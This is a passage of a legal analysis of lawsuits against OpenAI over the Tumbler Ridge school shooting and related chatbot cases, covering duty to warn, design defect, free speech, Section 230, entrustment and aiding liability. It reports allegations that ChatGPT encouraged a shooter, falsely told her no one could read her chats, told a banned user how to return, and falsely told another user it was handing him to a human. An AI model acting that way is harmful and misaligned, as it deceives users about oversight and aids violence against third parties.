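*Tarasoff* alarmed therapists because it seemed to make them liable whenever a patient later hurt somebody. California's legislature responded in 1985 with section 43.92 of the Civil Code, under which a therapist is liable for failing to protect others only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a "reasonably identifiable victim or victims". The therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

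The duty to warn can apply even if the patient does not name the victim. Lior writes that Poddar named his victim, but in the court's account he spoke of an unnamed girl whom the therapist could readily identify. The court added that therapists need not investigate to work out whom a patient means, though sometimes a moment's reflection will reveal who it is.

By that standard, a school in a small town can be an identifiable target. If the shooter had written that she meant to attack the secondary school in her town, anyone who knew her address could have quickly found the school and phoned the principal. The pupils and staff of a single school are a limited group, so it should not matter that someone reading the threat could not list them.

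According to OpenAI's motion, more than 10,000 messages from the shooter's chats contain no reference to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School or to any plaintiff. The known targets in the published chats are a mall in Edmonton and a tower in Calgary. Stacey's complaint says that ChatGPT's last message to the shooter came on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". The title does not name the school, and the conversation was on the shooter's second account, which OpenAI says it had not yet found.

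If she announced the attack on the mall before the ban, OpenAI might have had a duty to shoppers in Edmonton, but that would not help the plaintiffs much. In *Hedlund v. Superior Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court extended a therapist's duty to the small son of a threatened woman, because a child was likely to be beside his mother when the attack came. A threat against the mall gave much less reason to expect an attack on a school in another province.

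*Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) is even worse for the plaintiffs. A juvenile offender had told the authorities that he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood if released. The county released him into his mother's custody, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The boy's parents said the county should have warned the local police, the neighbours or the mother. The California Supreme Court rejected their claim because the offender had not identified a particular child. It feared that such a duty would lead to a "cacophony of warnings" that nobody would pay attention to.

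That worry makes most sense for warnings to the public. No one can warn a victim they can't identify, but the police can visit a dangerous person without knowing whom she might attack. OpenAI seems to have accepted this when it loosened its referral criteria. But the parents in *Thompson* also argued that the police should have been called, and they lost.

Some courts outside California have taken the broader view. In *Lipari v. Sears* (1980), a psychiatric patient had fired a shotgun into a crowded nightclub in Omaha. A federal judge in Nebraska refused to limit the hospital's duty to victims its staff could have identified, and held that it was enough if the staff could have foreseen danger to people in the victims' position. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would find it much easier to establish a duty under that rule.

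Section 43.92 protects only psychotherapists, and OpenAI insists that it isn't one, so it can't claim the statute's protection directly. That probably matters little. A California therapist who had treated the shooter for a year would not have been liable unless the shooter had threatened someone identifiable. It would be very odd to hold a content reviewer who had never met the shooter to a stricter standard, and this is OpenAI's best argument on duty. The plaintiffs can reply that the legislature was also protecting the confidentiality that makes therapy work, and that ChatGPT's users have less of it. Lior makes a version of this point and suggests that weak privacy online may support a duty to protect people.

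### What policy can and cannot do

In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court settled a long disagreement among lawyers by ruling that courts cannot create a duty to protect strangers simply because it would be good policy. Three young athletes had sued two sports bodies over sexual abuse by their coach. The court set out a two-step test. A judge first asks whether there is a special relationship or some other recognised reason for a duty to protect, and the claim fails if there is none. Otherwise, the judge asks whether policy is a reason to limit or reject the duty.

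In the same case, the claim against USA Taekwondo could go ahead, but the claim against the US Olympic Committee failed at the first step because the Committee had no relationship to the coach or the athletes. The Committee's considerable power over USA Taekwondo, and its resulting ability to prevent harm, was not enough without such a relationship.

This weakens much of what commentators have written in favour of a duty for AI companies. Lior argues for such a duty mostly by pointing to its benefits, which is a reasonable argument to make to a legislature or to California's highest court. But a federal trial judge who follows *Brown* cannot use those benefits to get past the first step.

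If the plaintiffs do get past it, Corley will turn to the policy factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). Some concern the link between the defendant's conduct and the injury: how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered it, and how closely the conduct is connected to the harm. The others are the moral blame attached to the conduct, the prospect of preventing future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance. Judges apply these factors to a general type of case rather than to the facts of one case. The type here would be something like violence by users whom a company's own reviewers have judged dangerous.

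For that narrow group, foreseeability is strong, since the reviewers have already foreseen the violence. The injuries at Tumbler Ridge are certain. Moral blame also favours the plaintiffs if a company understands the danger better than anyone else and earns money from the service. The connection between the failure to report and the injuries is weaker, because the police would have had to act on the report and stop an attack eight months later.

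The burden on OpenAI depends on how a court words the duty. One phone call to the police takes little effort, but a company that could be sued whenever it failed to call would make a great many calls, and armed officers would sometimes arrive at the homes of people who had been writing a novel or venting. *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023) could hurt the plaintiffs on this point. A woman said that her husband had brought COVID-19 home from a building site where his employer had ignored health rules. The California Supreme Court agreed that her infection was foreseeable but refused to impose a duty because the number of possible claims was so large.

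The plaintiffs answer that they are asking for far less. OpenAI already employed investigators and had a rule about when to call the police, and, according to the plaintiffs, it had already received a recommendation to call them. A duty limited to such cases would require no new surveillance and add little burden. This is the plaintiffs' best policy argument, and Lior agrees that the case is "relatively straightforward", because software flagged the content and people then reviewed it.

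### Whether OpenAI took on the job of protecting people

A legal duty can also arise when a person who had no duty to help starts helping. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, that person must then help with reasonable care. The doctrine might seem to fit OpenAI well, because the company set up a team to look for dangerous users.

That summary understates the requirements. The defendant must have undertaken to provide a service to someone else and had reason to see that the service was necessary to protect third persons. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant's carelessness increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed the victims, or that people came to harm because they relied on the undertaking.

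An argument from reliance looks hopeless, since nobody at the school knew that OpenAI was watching for violent users, let alone relaxed their own precautions because of it. It is also unclear whose duty to the pupils OpenAI could have taken over.

The remaining claim is that OpenAI increased the danger. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a motorcyclist was hurt at a junction where developers had agreed to install traffic lights but had delayed doing so. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because the missing lights left the junction as dangerous as before, and failing to reduce a danger does not increase it. OpenAI can make the same argument about its failure to call in a warning. The officers outside the laundromat in *Davidson* were there to prevent the kind of attack that happened, and that did not make them liable either.

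The plaintiffs have two possible answers. They can argue that the ban made things worse by moving the shooter to an account that staff did not know about, though she might have carried on just the same under the old one. They can also point to the allegation that OpenAI told her how to come back, which would be an act rather than an omission. If OpenAI did give her those instructions and she used them, this part of the case looks much stronger.

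The scope of OpenAI's promise is also a problem for the plaintiffs. Courts hold a party that voluntarily takes on a duty only to what it took on. If OpenAI undertook only to refer threats that met its own threshold, the plaintiffs would have to show that this threat met it, which the company denies.

### Whether liability would discourage monitoring

If a company becomes liable because its staff have read something, the easiest way to protect itself is to stop reading. Lior calls this a perverse incentive, and online services have faced it before. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not responsible for a libel it had carried, because it did not review what people posted. In 1995 a New York court held its competitor Prodigy responsible for a user's post because Prodigy did screen its message boards. Companies concluded that moderating posts could make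 them liable, and Congress passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act the next year, partly so that services could moderate without that risk.

The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted laws based on *Tarasoff*, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn for therapists raised homicides by about 5 percent. Therapists may have avoided dangerous patients or avoided asking them hard questions, and patients may have kept quiet. This is weak evidence, because it is one statistical study of a rare event and the states that adopted such laws may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that a duty to warn could make people less safe.

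On the other side, federal law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it but does not require them to search for it. The largest companies search anyway because they have strong reasons of their own to keep such material off their services. OpenAI has similar reasons to keep mass shooters from using its chatbot.

OpenAI is more likely to respond by reducing human review than by ending monitoring. It could let software ban violent users automatically, so that no employee ever judged whether a user was dangerous. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense, which they could do by asking what a company should have known, as the court did with therapists in *Tarasoff*. That test would remove the incentive to avoid knowing, but it would also push companies to read more of their users' private conversations. Courts can't easily avoid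 both problems, which may be a reason to leave the rule to legislators.

### How other courts have treated chatbot makers

Rulings and motions in other cases have so far given the plaintiffs limited help. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of a mother's claims against the maker of Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. Conway found that the mother had adequately alleged a duty because the company had released a product that created a foreseeable risk. But the boy was a user of the chatbot, so Conway did not have to decide what a chatbot's maker owes to people whom a user attacks. Florida's law on duty is also more generous to plaintiffs than California's.

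OpenAI has made much the same argument in a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University as it has in San Francisco. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told the court it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn. The claim that it could not have known is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where human reviewers looked at the account and considered a referral.

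Two newer complaints would test other versions of the duty. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide, sued Google in March 2026. According to Lior, the father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that no one restricted it. If so, Google had many more warnings than OpenAI is known to have had, but the danger was mainly to the user.

The other complaint comes from a San Francisco woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe. She alleges that a user's conversations with ChatGPT deepened his delusions about her, that OpenAI staff restored his account after its safety systems had deactivated it, and that she told the company she was his target. She says OpenAI promised to act but did nothing. Because her allegations include an identifiable victim, a promise to that victim and a decision to restore the user's access, a court could rule for her without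 accepting the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' position.

OpenAI's free speech argument matters less to the duty to warn than to the claims about ChatGPT's replies. Conway declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech, and another judge may well disagree with her. But protecting ChatGPT's output would not protect the decision by OpenAI's staff not to call the police. OpenAI could object that a duty to report forces it to speak, though the law already imposes such duties on therapists, and on teachers who suspect child abuse.

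Under the existing California cases, the claim that OpenAI should have called the police will probably be hard to sustain on its own, mainly because of *Thompson* and the lack of an identified target. It has a better chance if the plaintiffs tie it to what ChatGPT told the shooter and how she regained access, because they can then argue that OpenAI added to the danger it did not report. Corley could dismiss the first version and let the second continue.

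The judge will have to predict how California's highest court would rule on a question it has never faced. She cannot ask that court, because it takes such questions from federal appeals courts but not from federal trial judges. The appeals court above her can ask, as it did in *Kuciemba*, so a binding answer on the duty of AI companies may have to wait for an appeal.

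## Whether ChatGPT was a defective product and whether OpenAI aided the attack

Even if Judge Corley rules that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone, much of the litigation could continue. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI let a dangerous person use it, and that the company knowingly helped her carry out the attack. On the facts published so far, the design claim looks the most promising, because it doesn't require proof of what any executive knew. The aiding and abetting claim, which depends heavily on executives' knowledge, is the hardest to prove.

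### California's two tests for a defective design

A plaintiff who alleges a design defect claims that every copy of a product is dangerous, not just one that was made badly. The leading California case is *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting timber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load began to shift. He jumped off, and a falling piece of timber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising legs and better protection for the driver. The California Supreme Court set out two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff has to satisfy only one.

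Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how much worse it would have made the product. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which would help people suing a company that holds nearly all the technical evidence.

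The same court limited the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). Drivers know from experience that a car shouldn't explode at a traffic light, but they don't know how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision, so a jury needs expert testimony and the risk-benefit test to decide the second question. Either test could apply to ChatGPT. Many jurors will have used a chatbot and can judge without an engineer's help whether it should encourage a teenager who talks about a massacre. OpenAI could respond that only specialists can say how well a language model can distinguish a real plan from fiction.

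Strict liability for a defect also protects people who never bought or used the product. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a nearly new car swerved across the road, apparently because its drive shaft had come loose, and killed the driver of an oncoming car. The California Supreme Court let the victims in the other car sue the manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders need at least as much protection as buyers because they can't inspect the product or choose a different one. The children in the library at Tumbler Ridge also had no say in how OpenAI built ChatGPT.

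But in *Elmore* the product itself struck the victims, whereas at Tumbler Ridge a person chose to shoot them. The California Supreme Court considered a shooting in *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), after a gunman killed eight people in and around a San Francisco office tower. The victims' side sued the maker of two of his guns and lost, mainly because a state law barred claims that a gun's risks outweighed its benefits. The legislature repealed that law the following year, and it never covered chatbots. The decision therefore does not rule out the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' claims, though it does not establish that they should win. The limits on distress claims in negligence would probably also apply to the September plaintiffs here.

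### The design choices and the proposed alternatives

According to the complaint for Maya Gebala, quoted by Michigan Public, GPT-4o should have challenged violent thoughts, interrupted them or directed the user to real-world help. Her lawyers call the attack an "entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices". They object both to particular answers and to the model's general tendency to agree with the user and build on what she wrote.

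OpenAI had already acknowledged a version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The episode shows that the company could change how readily ChatGPT agreed with people and knew that too much agreement could be harmful. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the episode doesn't show that the version the shooter used was defective.

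Earlier suits propose safer designs in more detail. The family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, argues that GPT-4o fails both of California's tests. McGuireWoods (2025), an American law firm, lists the safer designs in the family's complaint: refusals that end a conversation about self-harm, a stronger crisis-escalation system, and safeguards already in use elsewhere. Adam Raine's parents argue that OpenAI already had suitable technology, which it used to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

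Those proposals could be adapted to violence fairly easily. ChatGPT could end a conversation once a user said that she intended to attack people, or pass it to a trained reviewer. Using a reviewer brings back the dispute over reporting, because a reviewer who saw the threat would have to decide whether to report it. Ending the conversation avoids this problem, but the user might just go elsewhere.

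OpenAI's updates may be the plaintiffs' best evidence that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI says that in autumn 2025, months before the shooting, it made violent content harder to obtain. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use safety improvements made after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective, because allowing this might discourage companies from making them. That rule would not exclude the autumn updates, though it would probably exclude most safeguards OpenAI added after the attack.

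The updates also complicate the plaintiffs' case. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, so the plaintiffs will need to show which model wrote each reply. A jury could find that GPT-4o was defective but that its replies contributed little to an attack six months later. If the most harmful replies came from a newer model, the plaintiffs would have to prove a defect in that model too.

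A safer design also has drawbacks for innocent users. Eric Goldman, the Santa Clara law professor who questioned these suits in April, worries that strict rules could make chatbots less useful to the people who most need them. Someone with frightening thoughts might be helped by a calm answer but feel abandoned if the conversation suddenly ends. Novelists and historians also have good reasons to write about killing. OpenAI can ask jurors to weigh these drawbacks under the risk-benefit test.

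A test by Mark Follman for Mother Jones shows how hard it can be to tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones. In spring 2026 he asked ChatGPT about keeping a common rifle working reliably, without mentioning any violent purpose, and it gave him detailed advice. When he added that he planned to practise "shooting a lot of things in a short amount of time", it gave him more advice and encouragement. An ordinary target shooter might write the same thing. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have an easier case to make, because the shooter had allegedly told ChatGPT that she thought about killing people.

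### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability developed for physical goods, and judges have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected their product liability claim against the publisher. The fault lay in the book's contents, not in the physical book, and the judges feared that strict liability would discourage people from publishing useful information.

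The court in *Winter*, however, distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. Both sides can cite *Winter* because ChatGPT is software but its output is mostly text.

Anne Conway, the Florida judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, drew a similar distinction in May 2025. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, but not for those about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. In California, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who sits in the same federal court as Corley, took a comparable approach in 2023 to suits alleging that social media harmed children. She considered features such as parental controls and age checks one at a time. A state judge in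 Los Angeles handling parallel suits refused that year to apply strict product liability but let negligence claims continue. Corley does not have to follow any of these rulings.

Jay Edelson has contrasted ChatGPT with a search engine to argue that it is a product. "This is not someone typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'" he said when he filed the September suits, according to Claims Journal. OpenAI has emphasised ChatGPT's similarity to a search engine. After a man who had used ChatGPT blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas in January 2025, the company told reporters that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet.

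When a chatbot has merely supplied a fact, it is a reasonable defence that the fact was already public. That defence does not cover ChatGPT's alleged praise for the shooter's work on a weapon, or its alleged help in imagining how people would talk about her after an attack. ChatGPT wrote those replies for her, so she could not have found them on a website.

Even so, separating design from content will be difficult. Unlike a faulty brake, a faulty chatbot causes harm through words, so every design claim depends on what the chatbot wrote. The clearest exceptions are false statements about the product itself, which look more like malfunctions than like opinions in a book. ChatGPT allegedly told the Tumbler Ridge shooter that nobody would know what she confided, when OpenAI's staff could read it. According to McGuireWoods, the chatbot also told Shamblin that it was handing him over to a human,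 then continued the conversation itself.

### Free speech

OpenAI compares conversations with ChatGPT to books and video games, and the comparison has force. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Company* (1981), a nine-year-old girl sued NBC after other children assaulted her, allegedly copying a scene in a television film. A California appeal court rejected her claim because the network had not incited the attack. The US Supreme Court had defined incitement in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) as speech directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it.

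That standard would defeat much of the Tumbler Ridge case if it applied. Nobody alleges that OpenAI wanted its users to attack schools, and many of the quoted conversations took place months before the shooting. Goldman told NPR that the suits are about speech and that chatbots should not count as defective products.

The plaintiffs can argue that the First Amendment does not protect a chatbot's output, because no one at OpenAI chose the words that the shooter read or meant anything by them, as a novelist would. Conway declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model qualify. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so she did not reject the defence entirely.

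Another answer is that the First Amendment gives some words little protection even when a person writes them. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed closely. A federal appeals court let them sue for aiding and abetting, holding that the First Amendment did not bar the claim. But the publisher had conceded, for the purpose of that argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession, and its usage policy forbids using ChatGPT for violence.

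*Weirum*, the case about the radio station's contest, may therefore be more useful to the plaintiffs. The California Supreme Court held that free speech did not protect a broadcaster whose words foreseeably led listeners to drive dangerously, and it did not require proof that the station wanted a crash. Later courts have kept that exception narrow because the station had urged its listeners to join a particular race.

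Corley could reach different answers for different conversations. A violent story has a good claim to protection, even if it is repellent, but practical advice to someone who has announced an attack has a much weaker one. If she drew that distinction, the plaintiffs would lose some of their most disturbing quotations but could keep the ones most directly connected to violence.

The same argument is under way in Florida, where a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting is suing OpenAI. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, so her case also raises the question of when a chatbot's answers count as assistance. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment does not protect the company from the suit.

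### Section 230

Section 230 looks like a weaker defence for a chatbot than for a social network. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by somebody else. If a user posts a threat on Facebook, the user is responsible for the words. The protection does not cover content that the service created or developed, even in part, and ChatGPT generated the replies that the plaintiffs complain about.

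OpenAI could argue that the user supplies the idea in a prompt and that the model only reworks text that other people wrote. The federal appeals court that covers California considered a similar argument in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) and held that a website loses its protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. If the shooter wrote a violent passage and ChatGPT corrected the spelling, OpenAI might well be protected. OpenAI would find it much harder to claim protection for an answer that gave her advice she didn't already have.

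The same appeals court allowed a design claim in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men had died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour, and one of them had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed. Their parents said the app encouraged reckless driving. The court ruled that Section 230 did not apply, because the parents were suing over Snap's own design, not over anything a user had published.

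OpenAI has pleaded Section 230 as a defence to the Raine family's suit. Conway's ruling in *Garcia* does not address Section 230, because Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the law would not protect AI-generated text, but his remark is not binding.

### Lending something to a dangerous person

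Negligent entrustment has the simplest rule of the three claims. If a man lends his car to a drunk friend who then hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the owner without proving a special relationship, because the owner supplied the car and did not merely fail to stop a dangerous driver.

The rule developed for physical things, so a court would first have to extend it to an online account. That seems possible, since an account also lets someone use something that the owner controls and can take back. But the harm must come from the dangerous use of what the owner supplied, as when a drunk driver kills someone with a borrowed car. The shooter killed with guns, so the plaintiffs have to argue that using ChatGPT to prepare for violence was itself the dangerous use.

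Unless earlier alerts turn up, OpenAI had little more reason to distrust this user than any other before the flag in June 2025. In *Osborn v. Hertz* (1988), a California appeal court held that a car rental company did not have to investigate the driving record of a sober customer with a valid licence. OpenAI can argue that it likewise did not have to investigate everyone who signed up. When its staff learned that the user was dangerous, they banned her, just as a car owner should take the car back from a borrower who turns out to be drunk.

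The claim therefore rests mainly on the second account. If a rental company bans a dangerous driver and she rents another car from an unattended kiosk under the same name and licence, a jury might decide that the company should have recognised her. It probably would not if her details looked like a stranger's. OpenAI's check for returning users missed the shooter, and the company has not said publicly what information she gave for the second account.

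One failure to keep out a banned user does not necessarily show that OpenAI was careless. The plaintiffs would have a better argument if the second account set off warnings of its own, because OpenAI could then have recognised a dangerous user without knowing that she was the person it had banned. The alleged instructions on how to return would also help them, because a company that tells a banned user how to come back cannot very convincingly say that it did all it could to keep her out.

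Courts have been most willing to accept this kind of claim when someone had specifically warned the supplier. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother phoned a Missouri gun shop and begged it not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. Two days later the shop sold her daughter a gun, which she used to kill her father. Missouri's highest court let the mother sue for negligent entrustment.

The facts alleged in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) fit negligent entrustment more closely. An anonymous San Francisco woman, represented by Edelson PC, says ChatGPT fed a former partner's delusions about her. Negligent entrustment is her first claim, ahead of ordinary negligence and product liability. The firm alleges that OpenAI's safety system had flagged the man for "mass casualty weapons" before a human reviewer restored his account. If so, OpenAI gave him access again after it had a reason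 not to.

Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI on 13 April 2026 to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was a temporary measure to prevent harm while the case continued, and Kahn did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for negligent entrustment.

### What aiding and abetting requires

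Aiding and abetting in California requires both substantial help or encouragement and actual knowledge of the wrong, so it isn't enough that the defendant should have known. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeal court held that a bank's awareness of suspicious activity did not amount to knowledge of the particular wrong its customers were committing.

Failing to act rarely counts as aiding either. Another appeal court ruled in *Fiol v. Doellstedt* (1996) that a supervisor who had failed to stop a colleague's sexual harassment had not aided it. So OpenAI's decision not to call the police can't easily support the claim that it aided the attack, even if it strongly supports the accusation of carelessness. The plaintiffs need to point to something the company did for the shooter, which in practice means what ChatGPT wrote.

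The leading federal case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, the family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism law. They said the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money but did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It looked for "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and found only that the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else.

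*Taamneh* interprets a federal statute, so it does not bind a court applying California's law on aiding and abetting. It still matters because the justices drew on general principles that state courts also use. They reasoned that the more a person helps with a crime, the less specific their knowledge of it may need to be for them to be liable.

ChatGPT's alleged assistance was much more personal than anything in *Taamneh*. Twitter only carried messages that the terrorists had written, whereas ChatGPT answered the shooter's questions and adapted its replies to her. OpenAI can respond that it offered her ChatGPT on the same terms as hundreds of millions of other users, including rules against violence. A jury could still reasonably find that the replies were substantial assistance, particularly if some contained practical advice that she used. The plaintiffs would find it harder to prove that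 OpenAI knew what it was assisting.

### Whether knowledge from June 2025 lasted until February 2026

The plaintiffs say OpenAI's reviewers judged the user a credible threat in June 2025, but such a judgment would not establish that the reviewers knew of a planned attack on the school.

The plaintiffs don't necessarily need to prove that OpenAI knew the target or the date. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court relied on *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a case about a burglar who killed a doctor while breaking into his house. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, had spent years keeping the accounts for his trade in stolen goods. A federal appeals court held her liable for the killing even though she didn't know about it in advance. She knew she was helping a criminal business, and violence was a foreseeable result of burglary.

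Unlike Hamilton, who knew of crimes already under way and kept helping, OpenAI's staff in June 2025 knew of writings about violence and closed the account. Any help that came later was therefore not connected to what they knew. If they had instead read a firm plan to attack a mall and let her keep using ChatGPT to prepare it, OpenAI might have been liable even if she later changed her target.

The plaintiffs would have to restore that connection by showing that someone at OpenAI had linked the second account to the first before February, or had read the second account and understood what she was planning. Edelson PC says the complaints accuse OpenAI of again doing nothing when the shooter resumed the conversations on a new account. That accusation assumes the company knew of the account, which OpenAI says it had not found. Automated alerts on the second account would be important evidence,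 but an alert that no employee opened would not prove what anyone knew.

The plaintiffs might argue that OpenAI knew because ChatGPT itself had described the danger. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not treat a company as knowing whatever its model has written. Doing so would be a large step, since a chatbot produces vast amounts of text that no employee reads.

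In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was very likely true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI would fit that description if it had switched off checks on returning users to avoid finding violent ones, but not if its detection system had simply missed the shooter.

The claim is still worth pursuing because of how California divides damages. A defendant that was merely careless pays only its own percentage of the award for pain and distress. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), the jury put 75 percent of the blame for an assault outside a bar on the attacker and 20 percent on the bar, and the appeal court let the bar pay only its share of those damages. A jury might likewise put most of the blame for the Tumbler Ridge attack on the shooter. OpenAI would then pay only a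 fraction of the September plaintiffs' awards, which would be mostly for distress. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), however, the California Supreme Court denied that reduction to people who commit deliberate wrongs. If a jury found that OpenAI had knowingly aided the attack, the company would probably have to pay the full amount.

### How courts have treated comparable suits

Few judges have ruled on these questions, and the most useful rulings mostly concern harm to the chatbot's user. In *Garcia*, Conway let claims against Character Technologies continue, along with an aiding and abetting claim against Google. The Google claim concerned its alleged help to Character Technologies in distributing a dangerous product, so the ruling doesn't establish that a chatbot's maker can aid a user's violence. Settlement talks in the case make an appeal of her reasoning unlikely.

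*Raine v. OpenAI* has produced no comparable ruling. Adam Raine's parents sued in state court in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered that their case proceed together with other suits over ChatGPT and mental health. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and says Murphy paused them until the court assigned a trial judge.

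The group's official name, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, does not mean that a judge has found ChatGPT to be a product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases discussed in the plaintiffs' motion were wrongful death suits, over people aged 16 to 48. A ruling in those cases that ChatGPT was defective would help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, but they would still have to connect the defect to a shooting by somebody else.

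The Soelberg suits separate the two kinds of harm more clearly than any others. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing in California state court as part of the coordinated group, while his is suing separately in federal court in San Francisco. Daily Journal (2026) reports that both estates claim strict liability and negligence, among other things.

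OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the one in state court. He refused on 13 April 2026. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging harm to others is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused her son's by encouraging self-harm. The ruling concerned only whether two courts could handle the suits at once, but the distinction applies to Tumbler Ridge because a chatbot might have adequate safeguards for a suicidal user and poor ones for somebody thinking about killing others.

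In some respects, people attacked by a ChatGPT user have a stronger case than users do. OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, and it can cite the terms its users accept. Adams and the people at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School accepted no terms and did nothing a jury could blame them for. But because someone else decided to attack them, it is harder to prove that ChatGPT caused their injuries. Adams's estate can point to conversations about Adams herself, whereas OpenAI says that the Tumbler Ridge shooter never mentioned the school or any plaintiff.

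In the Florida State University case, the link between the chats and the attack appears much closer. According to chat logs obtained by a Tallahassee television station and described by Mother Jones, the alleged gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union would be busiest. About three minutes before the shooting, he asked how to operate his gun, and ChatGPT answered. The attack killed two people and injured six. OpenAI says it identified the account only afterwards, so aiding and abetting would be difficult to prove there too. But a jury could more easily connect ChatGPT's answers to the violence. Law360 reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit, but does not report a ruling.

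Adams's case may matter more to Corley than the one in Florida, because it could lead a California appeal court to decide whether a chatbot's maker is strictly liable to a stranger whom a user kills. Federal judges normally follow such a decision on state law unless they have good reason to think the California Supreme Court would disagree.

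## Whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack

To win, the plaintiffs must persuade a jury that OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025 and that the call would have changed what happened eight months later. David Eby, the premier, suggested that OpenAI could have prevented the attack. Whether it could have depends mostly on facts about the RCMP and one household in Tumbler Ridge, and the police have published only some of them.

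### What counts as a cause

In California, a defendant can be held liable for carelessness only if it was a substantial factor in the harm. It can be one of several causes if it was more than trivial, but it doesn't normally qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. The Canadian test is nearly the same. In *Clements v. Clements* (2012), a British Columbia case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a claimant must usually show that the injury would not have occurred without the defendant's negligence.

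The plaintiffs have to prove that a call to the police would more likely than not have prevented the attack. California does not allow partial damages for a lost chance. In *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), a case about a late diagnosis of lung cancer, an appeal court refused to allow compensation for a reduced chance of survival. If a jury thought a call had a 40 percent chance of stopping the attack, the plaintiffs would recover nothing for OpenAI's failure to make it, while at 60 percent they could recover in full, subject to the rules on sharing blame.

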